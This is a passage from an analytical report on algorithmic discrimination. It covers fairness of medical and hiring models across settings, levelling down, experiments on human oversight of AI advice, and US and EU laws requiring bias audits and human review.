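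This is better evidence than a low bias score on a gender direction, because the researchers measured actual hiring decisions. But the experiment covered only two races and two sexes, and most of the prompts had no detailed job description. It also did not test whether the edited models still penalise career gaps. The method requires access to a model's activations, so an employer who rents a closed model has to rely on the company that runs it to apply the method.

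In medicine, removing a characteristic such as sex could do harm. Yang and colleagues point out that sex directly affects the risk of breast cancer, so a model should account for sex to the extent that it really affects the disease.

### Fair in Boston, unfair elsewhere

Yang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a repair still works on X-rays from elsewhere. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, twelve settings and three random starts. They then tested the networks on five other X-ray collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam.

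Networks that were accurate in Boston were generally accurate elsewhere too, but their fairness was far less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, networks with a small gap between age groups in Boston also had a small gap elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs, the correlation for groups defined by sex and race together was −0.50, so the fairest networks in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the sixteen combinations of task and grouping, and weak in three more. A hospital that buys a product based on the developer's own fairness test can't assume the result will hold for its patients.

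A network trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate on Stanford images. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women.

Even a model's overall accuracy can fall when it is used on data from a new source. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review, reports that models' specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear, fell by up to 24% when researchers tested them on outside data.

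Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a network that would stay fair. They measured how much each network's frozen layers revealed about the patient's group, as in the earlier experiment on race in X-rays. Networks that revealed more tended to have larger gaps. For networks that sort healthy from sick patients, the correlation for age was 0.82. This makes it more likely that diagnostic networks use what they encode about patients, but doesn't prove it. Across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and grouping, choosing the network that revealed least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six methods, adversarial training was the best on average at keeping networks fair outside Boston.

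Closing the gap had drawbacks even in Boston. Among networks for the same task, those with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, as one would expect from the theorem about conflicting fairness measures. They also did worse on two other standard measures of performance. A doctor who relies on the predicted probabilities may therefore be worse off with a network with more equal error rates.

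### Levelling down

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-served group does better or because the better-served group does worse. Closing it the second way, without helping the worse-served group, is called levelling down. A system that never diagnoses anybody has a false negative rate of 100% in every group, so it is equal by that measure.

Published remedies did even worse in vision models. Zietlow and colleagues tested a wide range of them on the celebrity photographs, including oversampling, adversarial training and penalties for unequal error rates, and compared each with an unmodified network. Averaged over 13 attributes, every existing method lowered accuracy for both sexes. The gaps shrank because accuracy fell more for the sex that had been better served. The original papers had mostly reported only overall accuracy and the size of the gap, so readers couldn't tell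 whether anyone had benefited.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is usually unjustified. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer. Suppose, with invented figures, that it identifies 90 of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, but only 70 of every 100 Black patients who will. The developer can raise the second figure to 80 by reclassifying borderline Black patients as high risk, but going further would cause too many false alarms. The figures can then be made equal only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. The system would miss ten more of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient would be better off.

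This is an unintended result of searching for the most accurate system that satisfies an equality rule. Changing a borderline prediction lowers accuracy only slightly, and both groups have borderline cases, so the program loses the least accuracy by raising one group and lowering the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this in both, though the models were simpler than deep networks. The usual way of reporting fairness doesn't show the loss. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, divide the less privileged group's average by the other group's. If the averages are 30% and 40%, the ratio rises from 0.75 to 1 whether the first rises to 40% or the second falls to 30%.

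The law doesn't clearly forbid levelling down. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black residents gained no pool, and the closure showed them that the city would rather have no pools than share them. Mittelstadt and colleagues think levelling down in software can send a similar message. They describe EU law on levelling down as more complex.

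They do allow exceptions. A university that has spent heavily on men's sport may have to cut some of it because it can't afford to spend as much on women's. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing all marriage licences until the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. By the same reasoning, a developer might hold back a product until it works for everyone. These exceptions involve scarce resources or temporary pressure, whereas detecting cancer in a white patient doesn't normally prevent a doctor from detecting it in a Black patient.

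### Raising the worst-served group instead

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum level of performance for every group instead of equal performance. A hospital, for example, would require the system to find at least 85% of future cancers in each group. Lowering the detection rate for the better-served group can't help to meet that requirement. In a test on census data about income, this approach raised women's rate of favourable predictions to match men's without changing the results for men. Total accuracy was lower than under an ordinary equality rule, and the researchers report results on the training data, which are weak evidence of how a deep network would perform on new people.

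Group DRO is stronger evidence that accuracy for the worst-served group can improve with little loss of average accuracy. In the hair-colour task, the version with a strong penalty more than doubled the worst group's accuracy and reduced average accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with ordinary training at standard settings. It made more errors in the other groups, but that loss is small compared with the worst group's gain. Zietlow and colleagues slightly raised both average accuracy and the worse-served group's accuracy in the simple two-group case by using generated faces. They recommend judging a system by its worst-served group's error rate, and collecting more data for that group until the rate is acceptable.

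The reply has limits. If a system flags more members of a group to find more cancers, it also raises more false alarms, and someone has to pay for the extra scans. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this and want hospitals to pay. Their method also adjusts the cut-off separately for each group, so it faces the same legal objection as Hardt's thresholds. And it can't help everyone when the number of places is fixed. If an employer can interview only fifty people, each extra invitation for group B means one fewer for someone else.

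A minimum standard at least gives a buyer a reason to look for a better product, as the Home Office did when it bought the police a matcher with more even error rates.

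## Studies of people and AI deciding together

Even a repaired system makes mistakes, and the usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that, as of 2024, only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. Texts on human-centric AI rely on this safeguard, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. This safeguard prevents discrimination only if the person notices bad advice and replaces it with a better decision.

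Two habits undermine decisions that people make with AI. Over-reliance means following advice that one should have rejected. Selective override means rejecting advice mainly when it conflicts with one's own preferences, which can produce unfair outcomes even when the system is fair. Suppose software recommends 50 men and 50 women for 100 posts, and a manager replaces 4 of the men with women and 14 of the women with men. The manager has accepted 82% of the recommendations, but 60 men and 40 women get the posts.

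### Choosing candidates with biased advice

Wilson and colleagues recruited Americans online to choose candidates for 16 occupations, half of them high-status (such as nurse practitioner) and half low-status (such as housekeeper). They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two CVs belonged to white men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and earlier raters had judged these four about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so an attentive participant would have to pick two men from one group and one from the other.

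The researchers simulated the AI. For moderate bias, they used the rates at which the three CV-matching models from Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 study, all deep networks, preferred white candidates. For severe bias, they recommended both candidates from one side and neither from the other. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| Advice | Advice favouring white candidates | Choices favouring white candidates |
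|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

With moderately biased advice, people's choices matched the software's almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. They resisted severely biased advice only slightly. The results for low-status jobs were similar. People followed the advice whether or not they had hired staff before, and so did those who called the recommendations poor. When the software recommended only non-white candidates for a high-status job, those people became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates.

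The design made the advice easy to follow because the good candidates were about equally qualified, so a participant could use the recommendation to break a tie without passing over someone better. A recruiter who sees one clearly better candidate might well reject a recommendation to choose someone else. But real shortlists contain many near-ties, and people can lose a job through discrimination in how those ties are broken. Professional experience may not protect much against this either. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research suggesting that even experienced recruiters who say they distrust AI may accept its feedback when its recommendations are inconsistent.

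### Professionals who mostly went their own way

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, got a very different result with professionals. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task for the researchers. In the hiring version, they had added up numbers for five minutes, and in the lending version, they had received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had added more sums or repaid more.

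About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that used neither. Both AIs were random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, rather than deep-learning systems. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

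Despite the warning, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they rated the two as equally fair. They didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the two applicants' grades were furthest apart, they chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

That small influence still changed who was chosen. Without AI, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. The fair AI removed this preference. The team's two accounts differ on the generic AI's effect. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), their conference paper, reports that the preference turned into discrimination against women. The detailed results in the later report show only that the bias against men weakened overall and reversed among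 male professionals. In both accounts, the generic AI shifted choices towards men and made Italian applicants less likely to be chosen.

German professionals still preferred German applicants when advised by the fair AI. The conference paper describes this as selective override, in which people rejected fair advice to get the candidates they liked. That may be right, but the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. They seem mostly to have chosen as they would have without AI, rather than using it as cover for their prejudices.

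Ignoring the advice probably cost them money. Lenders with the fair AI got back 107 points on average for each loan of 100, and would have got 115 by always following it. (The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers didn't test the models on a separate set of applicants.)

It is hard to say why Wilson's participants copied the advice and these professionals nearly ignored it. The professionals had money at stake, saw a grade for each characteristic and had just written down their own preferences, while Wilson's participants had four minutes and four similar CVs. A legislator who requires human oversight can't know in advance whether people will follow the advice or ignore it. In both experiments, biased advice led to more biased choices.

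### Better diagnoses and a wider gap

Help from a fair system can widen a disparity even if nobody rejects its advice out of prejudice. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists, 459 primary-care doctors and other physicians from 39 countries for *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. The doctors saw photographs from a set of 364 that covered 46 skin diseases and a roughly even spread of skin tones. For each photograph, they typed up to three diagnoses, then saw a deep network's suggestion, which they could put first, add to their list or ignore. The network was right 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy on light and dark skin.

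On the eight main diseases, the network's suggestions raised the accuracy of dermatologists' first diagnosis from 27% to 36%, and that of primary-care doctors from 13% to 22%. Accuracy was low partly because the doctors had a single photograph and no list of possible answers. Before seeing any suggestions, both groups were about four points less accurate on dark skin when the researchers counted all three diagnoses. The suggestions widened the gap by about five points for primary-care doctors but had no significant effect on it for dermatologists.

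The researchers suggest that generalists know too little about dark skin to tell which of the network's suggestions they can rule out. For example, the rash of Lyme disease is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin, but may look brown, black or purple on darker skin. A doctor who has seen it only on light skin would struggle to recognize a correct suggestion for a patient with darker skin.

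Primary-care doctors gained nine points on average, so a difference of five points means they improved on dark skin too, but by less, which is the reverse of levelling down. A clinic that judged the network only by the gap would reject it, and its patients with dark skin would get worse diagnoses.

### Learning a model's bias

People may also absorb a system's bias and apply it later without the system. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A deep network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time. The network exaggerated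 the bias because the participants' answers were inconsistent, much as the system in the kitchen example did when the photographs were blurred.

Fifty new participants then judged 300 sets of faces. Each time, they answered first, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer 33% of the time. More worryingly, the share of "more sad" among their first answers rose from 50% before they worked with the network to 61% in the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they can't have been copying it and must have learned the bias.

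People who worked with another person's answers didn't drift in this way. When the researchers presented the network as a human partner, the share reached only 55%. The network's stronger bias and people's knowledge that it was an AI therefore both seem to matter.

In a second experiment, accurate advice also improved people's own judgments. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, with help from simple programmed rules instead of trained models. An accurate program reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A program that overestimated by 25 points raised their estimates by only about 2 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large relative to their starting points.

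A third experiment came closer to measuring discrimination. Participants looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, they were more likely than before to pick a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no change. The experiment measured a stereotype, since participants were not asked who should get the job.

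### Does oversight legitimise flawed systems?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they fail to help and also do harm. Green argues that people can't do the job these policies give them, because they don't reliably tell good advice from bad. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) adds that overseers also have many cases to review and little time.

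Second, a safeguard that doesn't work can be worse than none. An agency that might have hesitated to buy a faulty algorithm goes ahead because an official will check the results. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. One example is the Home Office's assurance that investigators always look for other evidence before acting on a face match, which inspectors later contradicted.

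Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all under Green's proposal, and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process and could reject it. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, but a committee can approve things as carelessly as an official can. The proposal also covers only government, so it wouldn't apply to a private employer's hiring software.

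The first step is also a little too strong if it means that human checks are useless. When the network in Groh's experiment was wrong, doctors gave up a correct first diagnosis for its suggestion less than 2% of the time, so their expertise did protect patients there. The experiments support Green's demand for evidence about each form of oversight more than they support rejecting oversight in general.

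### Is the system worse than the people it replaces?

People deciding alone, the usual alternative to a biased system, also discriminate. The evidence on which is worse varies by task. In Gao's paired tests, newer chat models did not share American employers' preference for white names. However, deep networks missed disease on disadvantaged groups' chest X-rays more consistently than radiologists did. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli in which using a simple language model instead of recruiters to screen CVs cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds.

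The design of the system can decide the answer. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman compared recruiters at a large American company with two kinds of screening model, using records of past applications. One kind was conventional and picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of success + bonus for how little the model knows about such applicants

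Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance of being hired for an applicant who resembles thousands of earlier ones, and 28% for an applicant who resembles only forty. If it adds a bonus of 1 point for the first and 8 points for the second, the second applicant scores higher and gets the interview, and the model learns from the result. The researchers estimated that both this model and a conventional one without the bonus would pick applicants more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. But the conventional model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, while the model with the bonus selected more. Both models were forms of logistic regression, not deep networks. The researchers measured success by whether the company would hire the person after an interview, so any prejudice among the interviewers would have affected that measure.

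Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a field experiment in 2025 with a deep-learning system, a voice agent built on a large language model. About 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines had an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with the agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the agent received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after a month. They reported gender discrimination by the interviewer about half as often. These reports measure how applicants felt the interviewer had treated them, but don't establish whether equally good men and women had equal chances of an offer.

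### Can we inspect a model more easily than a mind?

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove and correct. They say it is hard to prove that a person discriminated. A recruiter can offer a respectable reason for almost any rejection and may not know the real one, and nobody can rerun the recruiter's decision with only the applicant's race changed.

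People choose an algorithm's label, inputs and training method, and an investigator can question each choice. The investigator can also run the model on altered applications, and calculate how many more people from one group a different rule would select and how much accuracy would be lost. Repairs can also be quick. In the hospital case, a new label removed most of the disparity, while a training course would be unlikely to change the habits of thousands of doctors that much.

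I can't refute the claim that a model is easier to test than a recruiter, provided that somebody is allowed to test it. Outsiders seldom get that access, as the Workday case and the British police's secret threshold show. The four authors recognise this problem and want the law to require records that investigators can examine. Deep networks are also harder to inspect than simpler models, and inspecting the model alone would miss what people do with its advice.

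### One model used by many employers

When many companies buy the same model, it can shut an applicant out of all of them, whereas a prejudiced recruiter can shut her out of one. For example, if five employers each have a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant and make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If all five use the same model with the same threshold and she sends the same CV, the chance is 40%.

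The harm also falls unequally. In the first hiring example, the network missed 40% of suitable people in group B and 20% in group A. If five employers had those error rates but made their errors independently, about 102 of every 10,000 suitable people in group B would be rejected by all five, compared with 3 in group A. If the five shared one model, those numbers would be 4,000 and 2,000. Each employer's own audit would give the same result in both situations, so none would notice the difference.

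Many human employers share the same prejudices, so their errors aren't independent, but discrimination still varies a good deal between employers. In the field experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, so a Black applicant could find better treatment at another company. Software seems to offer less variety, although companies that buy the same software can set different criteria. Connor Toups and colleagues reported in 2023 that commercial AI systems from different companies failed on the same inputs more often than independent errors would explain.

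Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that employers can hire worse staff overall if they all use the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement.

### When does oversight help?

Researchers and officials have proposed four conditions under which a human check should work better, and the experiments have tested them very unevenly.

These experiments only partly tested whether training helps. Half of Wilson's participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, which some companies use in bias courses, before choosing candidates. This raised the selection of Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs by about 13 percentage points, a promising result, but no single comparison was statistically significant. None of the experiments tested a course on how to use the AI. In Groh's study, primary-care doctors who said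 they had enough training on dark skin were five points more accurate in diagnosing patients with dark skin than those who didn't, but that gap could be due to chance, and better doctors may have sought more training.

Groh's doctors and Glickman and Sharot's participants all made their own judgement before they saw the advice. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, but answering first probably helped the doctors keep their correct diagnoses. Glickman and Sharot's participants still drifted towards the network's bias over a few hundred trials, so answering first may protect a single decision but not the judgement of someone who uses the same system every day. Groh's team also found that dermatologists used the button for putting the network's suggestion first less often when it was at the bottom of the list, and this lowered their final accuracy by 12 points.

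Every participant had the authority to refuse the advice, so the experiments could not measure what that authority adds. Wilson's results suggest that authority alone isn't enough. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) warn in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, a position paper without new data, that overseers without training, competence or authority lend a system false legitimacy. Formal authority may also have little effect at work. In follow-up interviews, professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

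The last condition is information about outcomes by group. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but none of these experiments tested this. Such data would help because bias is hard to detect in a few decisions. An even-handed recruiter making ten decisions has about a one-in-six chance of favouring white candidates in at least seven, so a recruiter whom the software had led to favour them 75% of the time would notice nothing odd. Over a hundred decisions, an even-handed recruiter would almost never favour them 75 times. The bias becomes visible only when someone adds up the results, which a person reviewing one application at a time does not do.

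## What laws, audits and participation have achieved

New York City was among the first governments to require employers to count the results of hiring software by group. It began enforcing its law in 2023, and American states and the European Union have since made other parts of human-centric AI legal requirements. It is unclear whether these rules have prevented any discrimination, because some have yet to take effect and researchers have barely measured the effects of the rest.

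### New York's hiring audits

Local Law 144 covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. It covers simple statistical models as well as deep networks, so an audit can be complete without disclosing which kind the employer uses. Employers must commission an independent bias audit every year and post the results, and they must tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

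The auditor works out an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, according to AI Audits USA. Here is the calculation for combinations, using an invented tool and 1,000 applicants:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 108 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 180 | 63 | 35% | 0.88 |
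| Black women | 120 | 30 | 25% | 0.63 |

An auditor who looked at one characteristic at a time would have found ratios of 0.85 for women and 0.81 for Black applicants, both above four-fifths. The law's requirement that auditors check combinations of characteristics is therefore a strength. But the employer can publish the 0.63 ratio and keep using the tool, because the city's rules set no minimum.

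For tools that only give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a disparity at the top of the list, which is the only part that matters if the employer interviews only the top-scoring 5%. The audit also leaves out age and disability, two of the main grounds in the case against Workday.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues studied compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices about the use of hiring tools. The 373 employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that their recruiters' involvement keeps a tool outside the law's definition, a decision the law leaves to them. An outsider therefore can't distinguish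 an employer with nothing to report from one that is hiding a bad result.

The city department that enforces the law had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025, which called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team found 17. Mills adds that complaints were misdirected and that the department checked posted audits only superficially. The department struggled most with employers that had disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

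The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts separately, so a full year could cost $546,500. But an employer with a bad ratio will also consider that the city is unlikely to notice a violation, and that rejected applicants could quote a published ratio in court. The department has promised to carry out most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, which may change how employers weigh these risks. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Neither Wright's team nor the Comptroller measured whether anyone got an interview because of Local Law 144.

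### The federal retreat

The federal government has meanwhile moved away from judging employers by the effects of their practices. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close pending complaints based solely on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its rules against practices with discriminatory effects in programmes that receive federal money. The move against the 1978 guidelines and their four-fifths rule followed in 2026.

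None of these steps repeals the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so private lawsuits can continue.

The best argument for the retreat is that employers who fear a bad ratio will hire by race to avoid one. In a well-known example, the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam in 2003, then threw out the results because no Black candidate had scored high enough for the open posts. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that discarding the results was itself racial discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. According to the executive order, the threat of liability also discourages employers from hiring on merit. Defending a test can be expensive too, because even an employer with a sound one may have to pay experts to show that it relates to the job, and small firms are least able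 to afford that.

Opponents of the retreat reply that disparate-impact law calls for evidence that a criterion predicts good work, which believers in merit should want. In the 1971 case that established the doctrine, a power company required a school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that employees without them were already doing well. The requirement excluded far more Black than white applicants and did not improve the workforce. Title VII also does not require employers to prefer any group merely to correct an imbalance.

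This reply is especially strong for deep learning, because a network that penalises career gaps has no intentions and the employer may not know about the penalty. If the law punished only intended discrimination, employers would be safest if they never checked the network for bias. American courts already don't treat a low impact ratio as proof of guilt, and the fear of quotas is a good reason for that, but it is a much weaker reason to stop asking employers to justify their software. The loss of federal enforcement also matters, because a federal agency can demand every applicant's results.

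### Illinois, Connecticut and Colorado

Some states have moved in the other direction. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion if it has the effect of discriminating on a protected characteristic, whether or not they intend it. Employers also may not use postal codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and they must give notice that they use AI for such decisions. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counts this notice requirement among several recent state and local moves towards transparency. The Illinois ban doesn't depend on federal enforcement. But the state doesn't require bias audits, so an applicant may know that an employer used AI but have no figures on how it affected others.

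Connecticut's governor signed a broader AI law on 27 May 2026. Since 1 October, an employer there can't defend against a discrimination claim by arguing that software made the decision, Mills reports. This probably changes little, because American employers were already responsible for the selection methods they chose. Another provision may have more effect because it gives employers a reason to test for bias. When assessing a claim, the state's human rights commission may consider whether the employer did such testing, though testing doesn't guarantee immunity. Fuller notices to applicants, including the tool's purpose and the kinds of data it uses, become compulsory in October 2027.

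Colorado weakened its law on AI discrimination before it took effect. The original act, passed in 2024, would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In December 2025 a second executive order singled out the act on the grounds that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in court, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's Attorney General had confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, Lowenstein Sandler reports. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect, so the original will never apply (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

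Under the Colorado General Assembly's replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), employers, lenders, landlords and others must give notice from 1 January 2027 when software will materially influence an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the decision-maker has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then correct inaccurate data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The bill contains no duty of "reasonable care", although Mills describes it as imposing that standard.

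The act defines that review in unusually demanding terms. The reviewer must have training, authority to overturn the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the software's output. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and may not default to that output. These are close to the conditions under which researchers expect oversight to work. The right to correct data is weaker because it doesn't cover predictions or scores. An applicant could correct a wrong employment date but couldn't use this right to challenge a low score that came from a real career gap. The act doesn't require anyone to compare results between groups, and it excludes advertising, so it wouldn't cover the skewed delivery of job advertisements.

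Only the Attorney General can enforce the new rights, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. Given New York's experience, that looks like too little to find companies that disclose nothing.

People can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law, and the act helps them do so. It requires courts to divide fault between the software's developer and its user. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the act also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination, so a developer can't use its standard contract to pass the whole risk to employers. xAI's lawsuit could delay the act's start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

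### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, welfare, education and policing, and Annex I concerns AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the duties relevant to discrimination were due to begin for Annex III uses on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of them. The table gives the dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) for Annex III uses.

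| Duty, right or permission | Article | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | 4a | 27 July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation | 86 | 2 August 2026, but open to dispute |
| Examining data for bias | 10 | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight | 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental-rights assessment | 27 | 2 December 2027 |

The EU AI Act's duties to examine data and provide oversight start on 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other products under Annex I. Some of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025, including one on systems that infer people's race from their faces or other biometric data.

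Article 10 will require developers to examine the data used to train and test a high-risk system for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate steps against them. But much of what makes a system discriminate arises later, such as when its decision threshold is set. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring instructions that state, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for specific groups, though neither article sets a maximum disparity between groups.

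To compare groups, a developer has to know who belongs to each one. EU data protection law generally forbids the use of data about race, health, religion or sexual orientation, though not about sex or age. The original AI Act lifted this ban only for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to correct bias. The new Article 4a extends the exception to developers and users of all AI systems. They may use sensitive data only where it is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. National Law Review reports that Europe's data protection authorities had asked for this strict standard.

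Two of the safeguards could get in the way of good testing. One bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data, which may make it hard to bring in an outside auditor. The other requires the company to delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so it would have to collect new data to find out whether the bias had returned. For the newly included companies, Article 4a is only a permission. They can decide for themselves whether to look for bias, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* observes.

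Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on them, and reject or stop their output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The experiments on people working with AI give only weak grounds for expecting this oversight to prevent discrimination. The Omnibus also relaxed a related duty that already applies, under Article 4. Companies had to take measures to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and they now have to support its development without guaranteeing any particular level.

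Article 27 requires a fundamental-rights assessment before an organisation first uses a high-risk system. The assessment must describe who will be affected, the specific harms they risk, the plan for human oversight and what the organisation will do if those harms occur. According to the text in SpringLex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024), the duty falls on public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers. An ordinary private company that ranks job applicants is exempt. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises this limited scope and the lack of procedural safeguards, and calls for active participation in the assessments. The Omnibus lets organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessments and provides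 for a template questionnaire. These changes will save work but also make it easier to complete the assessment without consulting anyone affected.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that harmed them, as quoted in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). The Omnibus did not postpone this article, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right yet. AlgoSoc expects the article to have limited practical impact in any case, partly because data protection law already contains a similar right. An explanation of one decision also does not show how other groups fared.

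Article 77 of the EU AI Act could be more useful for proving discrimination. It lets equality bodies obtain documents that companies have to keep under the Act, although the Omnibus requires these bodies to make their requests through the market surveillance authority. There will be few such documents to request until the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin.

### Delay and the systems already on sale

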